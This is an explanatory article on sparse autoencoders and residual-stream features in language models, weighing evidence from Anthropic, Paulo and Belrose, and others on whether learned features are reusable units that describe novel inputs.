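# Do features in the residual stream explain how language models represent the meaning of new inputs?

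## What a feature is and how it is found

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, which must contain any information the model has about the text, such as its language, its topic, and who did what to whom. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Its central term is *feature*, which means something the model represents about its input, such as "this passage concerns the law" or "this word is part of a surname". Researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of these numbers.

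The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations. It yields thousands or even millions of candidate features, which people or other language models then name. Both the training and the naming rely on particular bodies of text. Researchers disagree about whether a feature that looks clear on those texts will also describe what the model does with text unlike them.

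### The residual stream

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

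x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this running sum, which it calls the *residual stream*. At any depth, the stream equals the token's first vector plus everything the layers have added so far. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its output. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. An *activation* is the value of this vector for one token at one layer.

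The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to represent something. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, and about as many in later layers read from it.

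### Features as directions

If single coordinates mean nothing, directions are the next candidates. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector should contain separate contributions for tennis, each player, a decisive victory, an event in England, and so on. The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text.

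The idea goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Early on, it was unclear how far such regularities extended. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

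Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form fails for at least some models, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has a good deal of support, but it is hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't show that the others aren't. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The dataset matters for new inputs because evidence that "gender" is a direction on one collection of word pairs does not by itself extend to other kinds of sentences. Frequency also seems to matter. One study they survey found directions for relations whose members often occur together in text, such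 as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

The basic formula has variants. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats a hidden state as an unweighted sum of concept vectors, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. Within this family, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, meaning that the model adds features in as directions, from linear accessibility, meaning that a simple inner product can read them back out. A model could have the first property without the second. The distinction matters in practice because each layer begins by applying a matrix to the stream, so linear accessibility lets the next layer pick out a feature in one step.

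A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, the model stores more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes *interference*, meaning that when one feature is active, measurements of any feature that overlaps with it also shift.

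Elhage and colleagues showed in toy networks that this trade can be worthwhile when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. They trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept more of them, though they overlapped somewhat, and five equally important ones formed a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues add that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

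Garg and colleagues worked out how many features can, in theory, be packed in this way. Suppose that a model has m features and that at most k of them are active on any one input. A number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is then enough to read every feature linearly to within a fixed error, and nearly that many are necessary. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of m, a stream with relatively few dimensions can hold a very large number of features. Doubling k, however, roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for a linear reading, whereas a nonlinear decoder would need only about twice as many. On this theory, a text that activates many features at once is harder to represent this way than a text that activates a rare one.

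### The sparse autoencoder

The formula does not specify the directions, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can estimate them from a large sample of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to train SAEs on the residual streams of language models. They used two small models with streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

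The autoencoder has a single hidden layer and works in two steps. In the notation of Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, an encoder turns an activation x into a code z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

W has one row for each unit of the code. The encoder takes the inner product of each row with the activation, adds an offset from b, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The code is therefore a list of numbers that are all zero or positive. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from it:

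x̂ = Dz

The columns of D are the directions that the autoencoder has learned, and together they form its *dictionary*. Training adjusts W, b and D so as to minimise, over many activations, the loss

L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the sum of the code, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Without a penalty like this, a network with more units than its input has dimensions could copy the input and learn nothing. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the columns of D have a fixed length of one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the codes smaller and the columns longer. A dictionary usually has many more columns than the space it describes has dimensions. For example, the autoencoder that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 65,536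 units for a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

A case small enough to check by hand shows the parts at work. Take a plane with three features, whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, this triangle is the best layout for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. Let D have the three directions as its columns, let W be the transpose of D, so that its rows are the same three directions, and let b be zero. Cunningham and colleagues tied their encoder and decoder together in the same way. Now suppose that the first feature is active with strength 2 and the others are off. The activation is 2d₁, which is (2, 0), and the encoder computes

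Wx = (2, −1, −1)

The correct strengths are 2, 0 and 0. Each −1 is interference, a shift in the reading for d₂ or d₃ caused only by that direction's overlap with d₁. ReLU sets both to zero, which leaves the code z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies d₁ by 2 and returns (2, 0), exactly the original activation.

The example also shows what the penalty does. The three directions add up to zero, so (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and infinitely many other codes all rebuild (2, 0) with zero squared error. But the penalty is 2λ for (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the code with one active unit. Sparsity is thus an assumption that researchers build into the method, and a dictionary that yields sparse codes is not independent evidence that the model's own features are sparse. The penalty also tends to make autoencoders of this type underestimate how strongly a feature is present. With λ at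 0.1, for example, the code (1.95, 0, 0) has a slightly lower loss than the exact code (2, 0, 0). Top-k variants drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest entries of each code.

The difference between real activations and their reconstructions, called the *reconstruction error*, can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million units. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

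Sharkey and colleagues call a unit of the code a *latent* because "feature" has several meanings. A latent is a product of one autoencoder trained on one sample of activations. Whether a given latent matches a feature, meaning something the language model represents, is an open question. The same is true of latents from related methods such as transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation rather than rebuild its activations.

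### Labels and probes

The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. The usual way to label a latent is to collect the excerpts on which it is most active and look for what they share. Because nobody can do this by hand for thousands of latents, Cunningham and colleagues used an automatic procedure that Bills and colleagues had developed at OpenAI. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the latent fires and writes a short description, which serves as the label. A language model then uses the label to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

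Scores varied widely among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. A label about the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than a label with no information. On average the latents still did better than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the output of two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. That advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the final layer. Some of the low scores may be due to poor labelling, because language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token, and the procedure doesn't show them how a latent affects the model's output.

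A label can also fit every example and still be too broad. One latent in the same study fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; other latents respond to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". Removing it from the stream mainly lowered the model's estimate that the next token would be "s". Someone who labeled it "apostrophes" after seeing a few top excerpts would make wrong predictions even on ordinary sentences.

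A *linear probe* starts with a property the researcher has chosen, so what it is meant to detect is named from the outset. The researcher gathers activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fits a vector p and a threshold so that the inner product of p with the activation is above the threshold when the property is present. In the three-direction example, d₁ would serve as a probe for the first feature. A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues discuss a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had represented the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not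 at first thought to use. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### What an input can be new to

An interpretation of this kind depends on three sets of text: the model's training data, the autoencoder's training data, and the excerpts used to label each feature. For a probe, labelled examples replace the excerpts. An input can be new relative to any one of these sets without being new relative to the others.

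It is hard to show that an input is new to the model itself, because a large model's training text includes so much of what people have written. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no spelling mistakes. They could then introduce typos and be fairly confident that the model had not been trained on any. They also fed the text to the model letter by letter, so that a typo could not change how words were split into tokens. They trained their autoencoders on the same stories, so the typos were new to the autoencoders too.

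Larger models and their autoencoders are usually trained on different text. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on activations from a dataset of chatbot conversations, which is much narrower than Llama's own training text. A page of old case law might closely resemble text Llama was trained on but be quite unlike the text used for the autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the kind of text used in pretraining generally lacked a good latent for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on text in chat format had one.

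The excerpts used to write a label cover a narrower range of text than the training data of the model or the autoencoder. A label may therefore give the wrong prediction for an input that is ordinary for both, even if the latent responds for its usual reason. This failure is the easiest to fix, since it only requires a better label. Fixing a narrow dictionary requires training a new autoencoder on broader text. If the input is unfamiliar to the model itself, the interpretation may not need fixing, because the model may represent the input badly and the features may describe that representation accurately.

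Inputs can also be new in different ways. *Unfamiliar text* has a form or subject that is rare or absent in the relevant training text, such as typos, an uncommon dialect or a specialist notation. A *new combination* joins familiar things that have not occurred together, such as a cake recipe in the form of a court judgment. An *unknown name*, such as that of a newly invented company, has no associations from training beyond those of its spelling, so the model has to get the rest from the surrounding text. A *new meaning* arises when the prompt redefines a familiar word, for instance by stipulating that "blue" means "forbidden", which conflicts with the model's old associations with the word. Names and redefinitions are an especially difficult test for a fixed dictionary because its directions were set before the name or definition was made up.

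### What an explanation would have to do

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. For features to support such predictions, someone given a latent's label and a new kind of input should first be able to predict whether the latent will fire. The scores described above test this only for the kinds of input in the scoring text. If that text comes from the same corpus as the excerpts behind the label, a high score gives little evidence about how well the label predicts firing on text outside that corpus.

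The active latents also have to carry the relevant information. They might all fire as their labels imply and still omit what makes the input new, in which case that information would be in the reconstruction error. One check is to run the model on the reconstruction, as in the GPT-4 test, and see which abilities get worse. Another is to train a probe on the latent activations and see whether it can still detect the property in question.

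A model may contain information it doesn't use, so an explanation also needs causal evidence that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label implies. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a test on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a competent model completes with "Bob". They first ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and recorded the code at every token. Then they ran it on the original and edited the stream one latent at a time, adding the latent's direction multiplied by the difference between its values in the two codes. The output moved towards that of the Vanessa sentence, and they needed fewer edits to get equally close than when they edited along principal components.

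*Steering* is a cruder version of the same test, in which researchers add a direction to the activations, or remove it, and observe how the output changes. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic pushed their model Claude along the direction of a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent until it kept talking about the bridge and claimed to be it. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that noticeable effects usually require strengths that the latent would not normally reach. Steering is therefore better evidence that a direction can influence the output than that it normally does on ordinary inputs, let alone new ones.

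These results need to be compared with those from linear probes, principal components and random directions. If any of these does equally well, the results don't support sparse latents in particular. The evidence so far is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a single latent that was more accurate than the official labels of a standard dataset on grammatical acceptability, but they add that usually no small set of latents captures the concept a researcher wants.

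Researchers could agree on all of these tests and still expect different results, because they disagree about what the latents are. Peng and colleagues argue that a model builds its representations from a stock of real, reusable features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them. Others regard a dictionary as one of many descriptions that researchers could fit to the activations about equally well, and they point out that autoencoders differing only in their random starting values learn different latents. A third view, close to Grindrod's, is that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the model's other representations, so no direction means anything on its own.

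## The view that features are reusable units of meaning

Chris Olah and the interpretability team at Anthropic have made the most developed case that features are real, reusable units. They hold that a model has a finite stock of features and represents each new input by activating a new selection of them, much as a new sentence combines familiar words. If they are right, someone who had found and labelled every feature could describe what the model represents even on inputs that nobody has studied.

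### The recombination argument

The argument starts from the number of possible inputs. Olah points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that the space of inputs grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so nobody can learn how a network behaves by trying inputs one at a time. He now thinks this holds even for someone who cares only about realistic inputs, though he once thought otherwise, because those also vary in far too many ways. In almost any photograph, for example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame from any side.

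Like a language model, a program may accept more inputs than anyone could test, but programmers can often understand it by reading its code, which is finite. To do so, they have to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one stands for, because they can't interpret a line like "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y are. Olah compares a network's parameters to the code and its activations to the memory, and concludes that researchers must split activations into pieces they can understand independently. Some splits seem arbitrary to him, such as one that produces a "car and cat detector" instead of a genuine unit like a "car detector", though he admits that it is surprisingly hard to define a feature satisfactorily.

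*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from neuroscience to show what a good split into features would achieve. A network that has to represent four shapes in four colours could have one neuron for each of the 16 pairs, such as "red triangle". Or it could have one neuron for each colour and each shape, eight in all, and represent a red triangle by activating "red" and "triangle" together. The reduction in neurons grows quickly with the number of properties. With ten properties of ten possible values each, 100 neurons would cover ten billion combinations.

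The two designs also differ on new inputs, such as a red triangle when the examples used for labelling included none. If the network has separate neurons for colours and shapes, the labels "red" and "triangle" come from other objects and still apply to a red triangle. If it has one neuron per pair, the red-triangle neuron has no label, because it never fired on the examples. Olah notes that a linear probe could detect "red" in this second network too, by adding up all the red neurons, even though the network has no unit for red. But fitting a probe without any red triangles provides no basis for giving weight to the red-triangle neuron, so the probe would probably fail to detect "red" in a red triangle. To tell whether a network reuses a feature, researchers therefore need to test the probe on combinations they left out when fitting it.

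Superposition complicates the argument. Olah describes composition, the free combining of features, and superposition as competing uses of the same space. A row of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible states. Features that can occur in every combination need a separate state for each combination, so at most m of them fit. A network can store more features only if most combinations are rare, because it can then use those combinations' states for something else. The network may have reused the states for a combination that never occurred in training, so the features in a new input with that combination may be unusually hard to read. If so, recombination should work best on inputs that resemble common combinations.

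Combining features also requires a record of which ones belong together. For a picture of a red circle and a blue square, the eight-neuron network activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", the same neurons as for a blue circle and a red square. Language models may keep track of this in ways that a dictionary doesn't reveal. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which work like reference tags and have no meaning of their own, and warns that a search for meaningful directions could miss them.

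Olah's long-term aim is to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* that such a claim concerns the worst case on inputs unlike the training data, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar data. Nobody can check every input, but with a complete set of features, researchers might be able to check each feature instead. He calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea". He also expects that a large model will have too many features for people to examine one by one, and hopes that they will fall into orderly families.

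### What the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet responded to

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a large commercial model, training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, and they trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may have been left in the reconstruction error. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

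One of these, for the Golden Gate Bridge, became the standard example of transfer. The excerpts that suggested its label were in English, but according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of the paper, it was also the most active latent, on average, on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained no images. Another latent that fires on discussions of software backdoors also fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

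The researchers checked some labels with inputs chosen to separate rival explanations. One latent fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it did fire on division by zero, so the team concluded that it represents errors in code rather than typos in general. When they forced its value far below zero while Sonnet processed the faulty Python program, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug. This is good evidence for one label, though the team suspected that many other latents represent other kinds of error.

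Two further prompts show what reuse might look like. Sonnet can complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues switched off each active latent in turn to measure its effect on that answer. The five with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents had the largest effect, followed by latents for rivalry and competition, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Sonnet thus seems to use different combinations of latents from the same set to answer the two questions. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

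None of these inputs was clearly new to Sonnet. The model accepts images, so its training must have included them, and it almost certainly also included text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The photographs were new to the autoencoder, which was trained only on text, but the foreign sentences may not have been, since that text was similar to Sonnet's pretraining text. Those sentences were new mainly relative to the excerpts used to label the feature. The results still support the view that features are reusable, because such an autoencoder could hardly respond to a photograph of the bridge unless Sonnet used a similar direction for the photograph and the words. However, they give no direct evidence about inputs that were new to Sonnet.

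The latents also transferred to images less cleanly than the examples suggest. Some fired strongly on many images regardless of what they showed. To remove these, the researchers discarded every latent that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, and the Golden Gate latent then ranked first for the photograph of the bridge. Without this filtering, the labels of the most active latents could have given a misleading description of the picture.

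### How much languages share

The bridge example concerns a single latent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much sharing there is across many latents when the same text appears in different languages. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, using latents from transcoders rather than from an autoencoder. The measure was *intersection over union*, the number of latents active on both versions of a text divided by the number active on at least one. If 100 latents are active on an English text and 100 on its French translation, and 50 are active on both, the score is 50/150, or one third.

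In its summary of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic reports that English, French and Chinese share features and takes this as a sign of "a degree of conceptual universality". A reader who reviewed *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* writes that language-specific features often lie near the model's input and output, while shared ones often lie in the middle layers. Haiku also shared more features across languages than smaller models did, which the reviewer suggests may mean that this kind of abstraction grows with capability. The researchers could separately change the operation in a request (from antonym to synonym), the word it applied to (from "small" to "hot"), or the language, as one would expect if the model combines separate features for each.

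The overlap between translations also rises with the length of the text, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). They considered whether the score mostly reflects latents that fire regardless of meaning, or whether the model builds up a fuller representation of the subject as the text goes on. To test this, they compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Both results favour the second explanation, because latents that fire regardless of meaning should give similar scores for first and last sentences. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. If it holds up, tests on isolated sentences will tend to understate how many features a model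 shares across languages.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives language-specific latents a larger role. It compares models trained with different proportions of English and other languages, and reports that shared representations formed even when no language dominated the training data. In the final layers, however, a small set of frequently active language latents helped turn the shared representation into a particular language, and intervening on these latents could change the output language. A description of only the shared latents would therefore leave out information about language that the model plainly represents.

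Whether this counts against reusable units depends on what the language-specific latents do. A latent for "French" that works with any content is as reusable as "red" in the earlier example. A latent for one word in one language is more like the "red triangle" neuron. *Interpretability Dreams* mentions neurons like this, for "token X in language Y", which Olah's team had seen in earlier models. Olah finds them encouraging because they form a regular family, which is easier to understand than an unsorted list. Still, each neuron represents one token in one language, so the neurons for familiar pairs would not by themselves represent a new pair.

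Sonnet's dictionary contains a similar mixture. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", its five most active latents were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. At most, the more general of these latents would apply to a bridge that opened after training.

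### Selected latents and missed instances

A few striking cases of transfer are easy to find among 12 million working latents. Even if only one latent in a thousand carried over from text to images, there would be 12,000 successes to choose from. Templeton and colleagues picked their four main examples because they had straightforward interpretations, and they say that the four do not represent the whole dictionary. To find out how common transfer is, a researcher would have to draw latents at random and test each label on the new kind of input.

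The team did use random samples to compare latents with neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, labeled and scored 100 latents from the smallest dictionary and 100 neurons, using the kind of automatic procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used. The latents did significantly better on average, so their advantage isn't limited to the hand-picked examples. But the comparison didn't test whether the descriptions would hold for images or other unfamiliar kinds of input. The overlap scores for Haiku avoid the selection problem because they count every active latent, but a latent can fire on both versions of a text without its label being right for either.

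The team also compared latents with simple probe directions, each made by subtracting activations on a few negative examples from those on a few positive ones. They could not interpret these directions from the texts that activated them most, and steering with them failed in most cases. The researchers acknowledge that probes built from more data might well do better. But a dictionary has another advantage on unstudied inputs, because nobody has to guess in advance which property will matter.

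Most of the evidence for individual labels concerns *specificity*, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the latent fires. For each of the four main examples, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 firings on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong firings matched the label very well and weak ones less so; the Golden Gate latent, for instance, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. *Sensitivity* measures how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. A latent that fires on 1,000 of a concept's 10,000 occurrences and nowhere else has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 10%. If such a latent does not fire on a new input, that is poor evidence that the concept is absent. For the safety uses Anthropic has in mind, such as noticing when a model is being deceptive, a missed case could matter more than a false alarm.

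Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. The Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check, since they tested one latent on one very typical sentence in each language. Researchers have since measured sensitivity more directly. A low score would not necessarily refute the recombination view, because the latent may represent something narrower than its label suggests, with other latents covering the remaining cases. The latents for San Francisco provide some evidence of this, as the smallest dictionary has one, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. But if the number of units grows with the dictionary, it is harder to say which units make up the model's finite stock.

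Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To search for a concept, they ran the model on its name, took the five most active latents on the final token, and had a person judge whether any of those latents' descriptions picked out the concept. They usually found latents for common concepts but not for rare ones. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, and that extracting them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

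*Scaling Monosemanticity* replies with the recombination argument again, that a concept without its own latent may still be present as a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The search for London boroughs would have missed any borough represented in this way, so the 60% figure doesn't show that the rest were absent from the reconstruction. But this reply makes the view harder to test. With millions of latents, someone who already knows what an input is about can usually find a few whose labels seem to add up to it. A more demanding test would be to write down which latents should fire before running the model, then check that they do and that no conflicting ones fire.

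## The view that features are a fitted description, not the model's own units

A dictionary can summarise a sample of activations well without matching the units the model computes with. The loss that an autoencoder minimises depends on the activation x, the dictionary D and the code z, but not on what the model later does with x. Training therefore favours any set of directions that rebuilds the sampled activations from a few active latents, whether or not later layers use those directions separately. Many different curves can pass close to the same data points and still be far apart where there are no points. In the same way, two dictionaries could give the same description of ordinary text but different descriptions of an unusual input, and the quality of the fit wouldn't show which description was right.

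People who hold this view can accept that latents track something in the model, as a latent that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge in seven languages clearly does. But they doubt that the latents are the units the model itself uses. If they were, researchers who repeated the procedure should get much the same list of latents each time, and a larger dictionary should add new latents without changing the old ones.

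### Changing only the seed

Training starts from random values for W, b and D, which depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with different seeds, keeping everything else the same. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained both on the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text, in the same order.

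The latents in a dictionary have no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the latents in one dictionary to those in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent a different partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They paired the latents once by their encoder rows and once by their decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

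With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as seeds were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. The latent matched with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might never have thought to look for the country names. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better scores.

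These percentages depend heavily on how the autoencoder is built and trained, so 30% is not a fixed property of Llama. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the code shared more latents between runs than top-k ones did, and in earlier work on smaller dictionaries of the ReLU kind, more than 90% of latents were shared between runs on GPT-2. Most of the experiments used MLP outputs, not the residual stream, but overlap doesn't seem to be reliably higher in the stream. Its latents overlapped less than MLP latents in two of the small models, though not in Pythia. Some apparent agreement may also come from using the same seed. Google DeepMind used one seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier success in matching latents across neighbouring layers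 depended on this.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Even if an autoencoder performs well, another run might not find the same latents.

The main reply is that the runs agree more than a latent-by-latent comparison can detect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in similar form in an independently trained autoencoder. Across many seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes, the stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare spellings or wordings. Although their individual directions did not recur, together they lay in lower-dimensional parts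 of the activation space that recurred across runs.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one run finds three directions in a three-dimensional part of the space:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and that another run finds

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, so each spans the whole three-dimensional space. But no direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above ⅔ with any direction in the second, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two runs have no features in common.

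But labels apply to individual directions, not to subspaces. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, the autoencoders have found real structure, but for the unstable latents that structure doesn't determine which directions to label. It's unclear whether a better method would. Paulo and Belrose think runs disagree because the loss has many separate low points, and different seeds lead training to different ones. If so, a correct set of directions could exist even though training often misses it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct latents from several runs and got more stable dictionaries without losing explained variance, which fits the idea that each run finds only part of what is there.

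The instability is worst among rare latents. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, although the pattern in between was less regular. This matters for new inputs because an unusual text presumably depends more on rare latents than an ordinary one does. A latent that matters only for unusual inputs would seem to have almost no effect when measured over a large sample of ordinary text.

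### Splitting and absorption

Olah's hope of checking a model feature by feature requires a complete list of features that don't break down into simpler ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the units on such a list *canonical* and argue that autoencoders don't find them. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique called stitching. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. They also trained "meta-SAEs", which are autoencoders trained on the decoder columns of another autoencoder, and found that a few simpler directions could often rebuild a latent's direction. These simpler directions resembled latents from a smaller dictionary.

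Together, these results show that a small dictionary leaves things out, while a large one includes more but has compound entries, like the "red triangle" neuron in Olah's example. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either look for the model's own units another way or choose whatever dictionary size suits the task. They add that autoencoders may still be useful tools.

In a related effect called *feature splitting*, several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet seem to show this, with one, two and eleven latents for San Francisco. Splitting alone doesn't refute the view that features are reusable units, since a category and its subdivisions can both be real. But anyone who refers to "the features of the model" needs to specify how finely those features are divided.

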